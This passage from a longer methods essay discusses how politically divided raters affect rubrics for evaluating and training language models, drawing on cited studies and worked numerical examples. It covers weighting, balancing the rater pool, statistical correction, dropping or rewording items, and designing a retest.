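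CoVal can't show whether these differences follow party lines. Only the participant who added a criterion rated it, so there are no groups to compare. The ready-made criteria have more ratings, but the released data don't record participants' politics, only their age, gender, education, country, use of AI and concern about AI. Even with political labels, the numbers would be small. About 17 people rated each prompt and roughly a third of the participants lived in the US, which leaves about six US residents per prompt.

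How ratings are combined affects how much the disagreement shows. In the full version of the rubric, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Suppose 16 people rate a criterion, half giving it 8 and half −8. The average is zero, so the weight is zero, the same as for a criterion nobody cares about. If ten people give it 8 and six give it −8, the average is 2 and the weight is 2 × 2 = 4. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 has a weight of 10. One person's strong preference can therefore count for more than a criterion that divides the whole group almost evenly.

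The condensed version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants. On polygyny, CoVal-core requires a response to mention gender equality and omits the request to stick to economic advantages. For a prompt from a parent who wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", one core criterion is to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent with traditional religious beliefs would probably object to that, and could reasonably say it clashes with another core criterion, that the model should not express personal opinions.

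In a follow-up study with new responses, the condensed version, which left out the conflicting criteria, matched the crowd's average ranking on 76% of pairs, compared with 75% for the full version. But an average ranking is a poor measure of what a minority loses when those criteria are left out. Both versions matched individual participants' choices only a little over 60% of the time. The new responses were also all variations on one that participants had already ranked top, so they may not have differed much on the contested points.

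### Keeping the item and reporting by group

If an item divides raters because of their values, a developer can keep it and publish separate results for each group. For example, a model might pass 80% of the time with left-leaning raters and 55% with right-leaning ones. Hitzig and colleagues recommend reporting results by subgroup or under different weightings when preferences are split. They also suggest removing a disputed criterion to see whether the ranking of models changes. If it doesn't, the dispute matters less for that comparison.

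Separate results preserve the most information, but readers no longer get a single score. They also don't solve the problem for training, because GRPO needs one reward for each response, so somebody still has to decide how to combine the groups.

Political groups may also be the wrong ones to report. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* that grouping raters conceals disagreement within each group. In their tests, demographic details usually did little to help predict a person's ratings, except on a US opinion survey, where political affiliation was highly predictive. They also had a language model infer and describe each rater's values from a sample of that person's ratings, then clustered raters by these descriptions. Just two clusters retained 51% of the usable information about raters on the survey and 60% on a set of toxicity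 ratings. An item that asks for a political opinion will probably divide raters by party, but on other items a party comparison could miss the main division.

When two flagged items have gaps in opposite directions, the gaps can partly or fully cancel in a total score, as Briggs notes. In the maths test Briggs analyses, two of the three questions with moderate DIF favoured boys and one favoured girls. Cancellation helps with averages, but it may not justify keeping both items, because the verdicts on a particular response may still depend heavily on who rated it.

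### Balancing the rater pool

Recruiting equal numbers of raters from each side stops the makeup of the pool from deciding the result. It can also reward responses that both sides accept. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, an equally split pool would give the one-sided responses an average approval of 0.61 and the balanced response 0.69. In an 80% liberal pool, the one-sided liberal response would score slightly higher than the balanced one, 0.694 to 0.688.

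The balance has to hold for each response. If a developer draws three raters at random from an evenly split pool, all three will come from the same side a quarter of the time. The developer can instead give more weight to the smaller side, but this reduces precision. With 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning raters, counting each right-leaning verdict four times gives a result only as precise as one from 64 equally weighted raters.

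Averaging also hides whether raters divide by politics, as pooled agreement did with items A and B. Splitting raters equally between two sides is itself a political choice, because it excludes independents and may not match the population that will use the model.

Balancing the rater pool is the wrong remedy for an item on which one group makes more mistakes. In the party platform example, right-leaning raters miss 20% of the misstatements and left-leaning raters miss 60%. A balanced pool misses 40%, twice as many as right-leaning raters alone would miss.

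### Correcting scores statistically

A developer can instead estimate how strict each rater is and adjust the scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish did this with the news summaries described earlier. A model called T5 had the highest raw average of the AI systems. After the adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the human-written summaries. One of the two had been scored by strict raters.

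The changed ranking shows that severity can affect a ranking, but not that the corrected one is right. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their analysis a proof of concept. They fitted the model separately for each system because they could not estimate a version that included the system as a facet. A rater's harshness towards one system could therefore count as severity. If that rater had noticed real faults that others missed, the correction may have removed evidence of them.

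Their analysis didn't group raters by politics or include a term for how a group reacts to a particular item. Adding such a term would be simple, but the developer would have to choose a target pass rate. Suppose raters on the left pass 60% of responses on an item and raters on the right pass 40%, a gap of about 0.8 logits. The developer could move the right up to 60%, move the left down to 40%, or move both to 50%, but can't tell from the ratings alone which is correct. If the gap comes from values, any of these corrections treats a sincere opinion as a measurement error.

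Correcting averages can prevent many errors at a pass mark. When Sunkavalli corrected language models' essay marks, the share of essays wrongly failed dropped from 56% to 10% in the worst case. But this can't resolve disagreements about particular responses, and there is nothing to adjust when raters favour their own side equally. Repeated marking made a model's score more stable but not more accurate.

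Corrections can also go out of date. Sunkavalli found that replacing a model with a newer version shifted the marks by up to 133 points out of 1,000. A developer who changes the raters, human or model, would need to estimate the correction again.

### Dropping the item

Dropping an item requires no extra raters or analysis, and it makes sense if the item duplicates another or has little to do with the rubric's purpose. Zieky explains that questions on military topics tend to be harder for women than for men with similar scores, so ETS doesn't write them for tests of general skills. But an American history test still has to cover the country's wars, and fairness, framing and opposing views are just as central to a rubric for political responses.

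Dropping a flagged item can make a worse response score higher, as the invented rubric from the first section shows. Suppose one response meets every item except "avoids harmful framing", which raters on both sides fail it on because it describes immigrants or police officers with open contempt. It scores 0.69. A second response lacks only a citation and scores 0.76. If the developer drops the framing item because it divided the groups on other responses, the first response rises to 1 and the second falls to 0.65. Training would then favour the contemptuous response over the fair one.

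A developer who drops every divisive item will mostly be left with items about length, citations and format. Both sides may agree about these, but Kennedy and colleagues warn that raters can agree on a biased assessment. If most of the flagged items concern faults that one political side cares about more, removing them also moves the rubric towards the other side.

If an item divides raters over values, a developer can remove it from the training reward but keep it in the evaluation and report results for each group. For faults that both sides recognise, such as the open contempt in the example, the developer can add a narrower item to the reward and pilot it separately.

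## Which rewordings help

If left-leaning and right-leaning raters score an item differently because of its wording, the developer has to reword it. The table shows six common fixes applied to the item "avoids harmful framing".

| Fix | New version | Effect on overall agreement | Effect on political differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an observable feature | "Uses no demeaning label for any person or group" | Mixed evidence | No test found |
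| Split a compound item | "Uses no demeaning label" and "does not blame a whole group for the acts of some members", scored separately | No test found | No test found |
| Define the concept | "Avoids harmful framing, meaning wording that presents people as undeserving of safety or respect" | Often an improvement | Indirect evidence only |
| Add examples from both sides | The same definition, followed by "such as 'junkies' or 'gun nuts'" | Improvement in one small experiment, though not with examples from both political sides | No test found |
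| Add a side-swap test | "Would you give the same verdict if these words described people on the other political side?" | No test found | No test found |
| Use fewer score levels | Pass or fail, in place of 1 to 5 | Raw agreement can only rise | No test found |

Researchers who compare wordings usually measure how well all raters agree or how far the average score moves. Neither measure shows whether the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning raters has narrowed. Suppose a rewording of item A from the earlier example raised agreement within each side from 90% to 100%, but agreement between the sides stayed at 60%. Pooled kappa would rise from 0.4 to 0.47, although the sides would still disagree on 40% of the responses.

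### Changing what a definition covers

*Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on definitions. In it, 354 Americans each read six news articles and rated them for linguistic, gender, political and context bias, producing 8,496 ratings. For each kind of bias, the researchers wrote definitions of three concepts, each in a short and a long version. Every participant saw one of the six versions, chosen at random. The long versions defined the same concepts but added explanation and gave three examples instead of one.

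A rater might understand "harmful framing" as any of the three concepts of linguistic bias. The first is loaded word choice, such as "Police crushed a mob" instead of "Police dispersed the crowd". The second is grammar that hides who is responsible, such as a sentence about benefit cuts that doesn't mention the minister who made them. The third is demeaning labels for people, such as "junkies". On a scale from 1 to 6, the articles averaged 3.77 for linguistic bias with the word-choice definition, 3.40 with the grammar definition and 2.97 with the label definition.

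| Kind of bias | Largest difference between concepts (points) | Clear effect of length on ratings | Alpha among raters with the same definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | 0.8 | Yes | 0.17 |
| Gender | 0.3 | No | 0.11 |
| Context | 0.2 | No | 0.18 |
| Political | 0.2 | No | 0.56 |

The choice of concept had a statistically significant effect on all four kinds of bias. Definition length affected only linguistic bias, where the long versions raised the average from 3.24 to 3.50. Agreement was slightly better with longer definitions (an alpha of 0.40 versus 0.35). Wessel and colleagues suggest that people quickly form an idea of what to look for and then fit any further detail into it.

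Detailed guidance may still help. The long versions left out borderline cases and counterexamples because these might have changed how participants understood the concept, but rubric developers often want that change. In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues described earlier, raters with detailed guidelines agreed with each other far more than raters with a short definition.

Participants could reopen the definition while rating an article. They did so for about 21% of the ratings of linguistic and context bias, but for only 6.5% of those of gender and political bias. People may feel they already know what the more familiar terms mean. If raters treat "fair" or "harmful" the same way, a definition behind a link will have little effect, so it would be safer to put the definition in the item itself.

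The low alphas cast doubt on the advice to name an observable feature. Labels, verb forms and word choice are all visible in the text, yet raters with the same definition of linguistic bias had an alpha of only 0.17. This may be partly because participants judged a whole article on six levels, and the statement they rated began with "In my opinion", which invites a personal view. Raters might agree more on a yes-or-no question about whether a response contains a demeaning label.

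Wessel and colleagues also gave the definitions to four language models. In nearly every case, changing the concept moved the models' ratings further than people's. For example, GPT-4o's average rating for linguistic bias moved by up to 1.5 points, compared with 0.8 for people. A developer who tests new wordings on a model grader could therefore overestimate how much those wordings will change human ratings.

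### Average political differences and article slant

After adjusting for the definitions in this experiment, Wessel and colleagues could rule out an effect of political orientation larger than 0.10 points in either direction for every kind of bias. They measured orientation on a scale from 0 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). If the 0.10 limit applies to each step on that scale, as it normally would for a continuous variable, people at opposite ends could still differ by up to 0.7 points, almost as much as the largest effect of changing the concept.

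Raters could still favour articles from their own side even if the average effect of political orientation were zero, because such favouritism can cancel out in the averages. Wessel and colleagues chose articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, so their data could show whether this happened. However, they used raters' political orientation only as an adjustment variable and report no test of whether its effect depended on the slant of the article or outlet. They also don't report whether liberals' and conservatives' ratings were closer under some definitions than others, which a developer needs to know to choose between wordings. The data are public and about seven people rated each article, so other researchers could investigate both questions.

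There is some evidence that instructions can change the gaps between groups of raters. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) summarises a 2022 experiment in which people marked arguments in texts under different guidelines. The differences between social groups varied widely with the guidelines. Rewording an item could therefore plausibly narrow or widen a political gap.

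### Adding examples

A codebook is a set of definitions and rules for sorting texts into categories, so it works much like a rubric. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-sorting tasks from 14 political science papers. Each researcher coded 100 texts per paper without discussing them with the others. Their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.87 for identifying negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric.

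The researchers tried a clearer codebook on one of the 14 tasks. Coders read advice that officials gave US leaders during Cold War crises and decided whether each text was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. The researchers' alpha rose from about 0.27 with the original codebook to 0.64 with the revised one.

The revised codebook may not explain all of this improvement. The same three people coded the same 100 texts both times, and one of them had written the revised version. Practice, or memory of the difficult texts, could also have brought their answers closer together.

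A randomised test with online workers avoids this problem, though it was small. Ten workers used the original codebook and 12 used the revised one, all on the same 20 texts. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement with Gini impurity:

Gini impurity = 2p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of workers who answer yes, so the measure is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.5 when they split evenly. The measure fell from 0.42 to 0.29 (p-value 0.005), roughly the difference between a 70–30 split and an 82–18 split. The workers' agreement with the three researchers rose from 60% to 66%, which could easily be chance (p-value 0.17). The revised codebook made the workers more consistent with each other, but it's less clear that the revisions moved them towards the researchers' interpretation.

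Even the significant result needs some caution, because the test compares 20 texts and doesn't allow for the small number of workers. A few careless workers in the group with the original codebook would have raised disagreement on all 20 texts.

Nakamura and colleagues describe the revision as providing clearer definitions and more explicit rules, but the definition and rules printed in their appendix are the same in both versions. The main difference is that the revised codebook has four example passages, two political and two military, so the result is mostly evidence for adding examples.

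The extra examples in the experiment by Wessel and colleagues made much less difference, possibly because the first few examples help the most and the short definitions in that study already had one. The original Cold War codebook had none. Graded examples also modestly improved a model rater's verdicts in the chemistry test by Rao and Callison-Burch described earlier.

None of these results show whether examples bring the ratings of different political groups closer together. Nakamura and colleagues asked the online workers about their education, income, political knowledge and news habits, but not about party or ideology. The examples in the study also came from both categories, not from both political sides.

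Examples could introduce a political slant. The long definition of demeaning labels that Wessel and colleagues used gives "junkies", "illegals" and "tree-huggers" as examples. A conservative rater might conclude that the item protects only people the left tends to defend, and a liberal rater might overlook insults aimed at anyone else. Adding "gun nuts" or "Bible-thumpers" would make it clearer that the item applies to everyone.

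### Definitions for a panel of models

Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, tested how written definitions affect where language models place Middle Eastern political parties on scales from −10 to 10. Gemini and Grok first scored the parties with only the names of each scale's two ends, then again with the definitions. On 187 placements that both models scored both times, the average gap between them fell from 2.81 to 2.50 points. In a larger check with eight models, it fell from 2.43 to 2.12.

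Gara argues that an arbitrary push in one direction would have moved the models' scores without bringing them closer together. But a definition can also pull every model towards the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. Gara acknowledges that this experiment can't separate the two explanations. That requires outside evidence about the parties, so Gara plans to collect human ratings.

One of the largest changes shows how hard it is to tell correction from anchoring. Without a definition, a model placed Israel's Likud party at 4 for commitment to liberal democracy, apparently because the party takes part in elections. With a definition specifying that a party's conduct in power also counts, the model gave it −3. Gara considers this a correction, and the new score was closer to those of the other models. But the definition also changed the question, so someone who thinks of democracy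 mainly as elections could reasonably prefer the first score.

Some disagreements remained because a sharper definition would have required a political decision. On a scale from opposing to supporting the regime, five of nine models put the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham at −9 or −10 and four put it at 7 or 8. All nine agreed that the group had overthrown the old government and now ran the country, but they disagreed about whether "the regime" meant the old government or the group. Gara had three model coders classify the causes of disagreement in the 22 most divided cases on this scale. They classified 64% as differences of interpretation like this one, 18% as conflicting facts and 18% as confusion about the definition.

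A rubric item can have the same problem, as "gives due weight to the people affected" did in the earlier abortion example.

### Observable features and separate items

Rao and Callison-Burch report that two models disagreed roughly twice as often on items about critical analysis as on items about listing things or going into depth. This seems to support writing items about observable features, but it doesn't show that rewriting an analysis item as a listing item would halve the disagreement.

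Rao and Callison-Burch warn against this conclusion. They sorted the items by keywords after the fact, and one item could belong to several categories. Items with a quantitative requirement had the highest disagreement rate, 37%, even though they sound as observable as an item can be. Both this figure and the 15% for listing items are unreliable, because they come from only 30 and 27 judgments, respectively.

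The models also differed in severity. In 452 of their 600 disagreements, Gemini passed a response that Claude failed. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from Gemini being more lenient, and clearer wording might not change that.

The results for people are no more decisive. In the studies of performance ratings discussed in the first section, Paquin and colleagues found that agreement could rise as items became less observable. Naming a feature is still worth trying because raters can then point to the words they disagree about, but it may not improve agreement.

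The case for splitting compound items rests mostly on reasoning. "Avoids harmful framing" covers insults, unfair blame and misleading omissions, and two raters with different priorities may fail different responses. If they score these faults separately, the developer can see which one they disagree about. But splitting can change the item's weight. If a 0.9-point item becomes three items worth 0.9 each, framing will count three times as much, so each new item should get a weight of 0.3.

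Choosing which words to change is also difficult. ACT's expert panels know which test questions were flagged but almost never find a reason for the flags. People who rewrite a rubric item may be no better at guessing what caused the gap, so it makes sense to interview raters first and to test more than one rewording.

### Asking raters to swap the sides

In a side-swap test, raters imagine the same wording applied to the other political side. For instance, a rater who passes a response that calls immigrants "a burden on the city" would consider whether they'd also pass one that said this about police officers. This could help raters notice a double standard. It could also have little effect, since raters have to imagine the other response and may believe they are already being fair. Showing them a real response with the sides swapped would be a stronger test.

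The test also assumes that the two sides are comparable. Raters may dispute this, since Womick and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives disagree about who is especially vulnerable. A liberal rater may sincerely believe that the same words do more harm to immigrants than to police officers, and so have a reason to give different verdicts. Telling raters to treat the two cases alike would favour the conservative view. The test is easier to defend for items where liberals and conservatives both accept that the same standard should apply, such as "describes both parties' positions correctly".

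### Using fewer score levels

Merging score levels can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so raw agreement can't fall. Merging also increases agreement by chance. Two raters who choose at random agree 20% of the time on a five-level scale and 50% of the time on a two-level scale.

Merging rating levels can make a political gap disappear or look much larger, depending on where the developer sets the cutoff. Suppose left-leaning raters give every response a 3 and right-leaning raters give every response a 4, a difference of one point. The groups agree on every response if 3 counts as a pass, but disagree on every response if only 4 and 5 do.

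Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, measured how much the choice of scale affects model raters. Five models scored texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on scales with 3, 5, 11 or 21 points. Jo and colleagues then converted the scores to a range from 0 to 1 and divided that range into three equal categories. Changing only the number of points moved 18% of the texts to another category. A detailed rubric hardly affected how sensitive the models were to the scale.

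They also compared scales centred on zero with scales that had no negative numbers. Switching between the two changed the category of about 20% of the texts, and toxicity ratings were especially affected. The models seemed to treat 0 on the centred scales as "not toxic", although it was meant to be the midpoint. Jo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people used the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to 5 than when it ran from 0 to 10. An item about how much bias a response contains should therefore start at zero, and only an item about the direction of the bias needs negative numbers.

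Research on people has not settled how many levels a rating scale should have. According to Jo and colleagues, some studies find that more levels make ratings more consistent, while others find that very fine scales make them less consistent. Neither their experiment nor these studies compare raters by politics, so it is sensible to collect ratings on the original scale and then test several ways of merging the levels. If a political gap appears at only one cut-off, the description of that level probably needs work.

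### Agreement gained by changing the question

A rewording can improve agreement by making the item measure something easier to judge. Suppose 20 of 100 responses describe a group of people with contempt, but only four of them use a demeaning label. Left-wing and right-wing raters might disagree about many of the 20 if the item is "avoids harmful framing". If it is reworded to "uses no demeaning label", they would probably all fail the same four. The political gap would disappear, but the other 16 contemptuous responses would now pass.

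Nakamura and colleagues make a similar point about codebooks. Counting keywords is easy to repeat but usually fails to capture the concept researchers care about. They also warn that a rule to answer "no" in all unclear cases can raise agreement but make the results less valid.

A rewording can also remove the gap between rater groups by adopting one side's definition. Suppose the new item defines harmful framing as wording that "reinforces the disadvantage of a marginalised group". Both groups follow the instruction, and each passes 90% of left-leaning responses and 60% of right-leaning ones, even though the responses are mirrored and equal in quality. Because the groups' pass rates match and neither group favours its own side, b and d are both zero in the regression with terms for rater group and response slant.

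The problem does show up in the remaining term, c, which compares right-leaning and left-leaning responses across all raters and is −1.8 logits here. Before the rewording, left-leaning raters might have preferred left-leaning responses and right-leaning raters the reverse, leaving c near zero. Now all raters score the right-leaning responses lower because the new wording requires it. The agreement statistics would look excellent, but a model trained on this item would learn to lean left.

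A nonzero c doesn't always mean that the item is unfair, since the responses may be less equal than their writers intended. But if c changes a lot when only the wording changes, the new wording caused the shift. The developer can then decide whether they are willing to defend the definition publicly.

### Designing the retest

The retest should compare the old and new wordings on the 20 or so responses that the developer held back from the pilot. These should include mirrored pairs, planted faults and many borderline cases. Wessel and colleagues found that for three of the four kinds of bias, definitions mattered most for articles with middling scores, so a retest on obvious cases could miss the effect of a rewording.

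The raters should also be new, because people who used the old wording may keep applying their earlier interpretation. A computer can randomly assign each rater to the old or new version of each item, separately for liberals and conservatives. No rater should see both versions of an item, since comparing them could reveal what the developer hopes to find. If several items have new versions, it is best to randomize each one separately, so that the effect of each rewording can be measured on its own.

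The main result is the change in the political gap:

change = gap with the old wording − gap with the new wording

Unlike the original DIF analysis, this comparison doesn't require anchor items to measure the improvement, because random assignment makes the general difference in severity between left- and right-leaning raters about the same for both wordings. Suppose right-leaning raters are 0.3 logits stricter in general, and the item adds 0.7 with the old wording and 0.2 with the new one. The raw gaps are 1.0 and 0.5, and subtracting them cancels the general difference, leaving the 0.5 reduction in the item's own effect. The developer still needs anchor items to judge how much of the remaining 0.5 gap comes from the item.

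Detecting a change in the gap between political groups takes more raters than detecting the gap itself, because the estimates for the old and new wordings are both uncertain. Suppose each rater scores 10 responses, about half of them pass, and verdicts from the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier calculations. With 60 raters per political group for each wording, or 240 people, the chance of detecting a 0.43-logit reduction in the gap is only 48%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 130 raters per group for each wording, or about 520 people.

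The retest needn't cost more than the pilot, however, because it covers only a few items. If each person rates 10 responses on five items, the 50 ratings would take about 20 minutes at the pace in the study by Ali and colleagues. At $12 an hour, 520 people would cost $2,080 before fees and exclusions, compared with $2,880 for the 120 people in the pilot.

A smaller gap isn't enough to show that the new wording is better. If it confuses everyone so much that they answer at random, the political gap will disappear too. The developer should therefore set limits in advance for several results:

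| Result with the new wording | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The political gap is as large as before | The rewording missed the cause, or the gap comes from values |
| Agreement within each side falls | The new wording is harder to understand |
| More responses with planted faults pass | The item now measures something narrower or easier |
| Both groups now favour the same side's mirrored responses | The new wording has adopted one side's definition |

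If the developer tests several new wordings and keeps the one with the smallest gap, that gap will probably underestimate the true one, for the same reason that flagged items look worse than they are. Testing the chosen wording on a few more responses and raters, set aside for this purpose, would give a fairer estimate.
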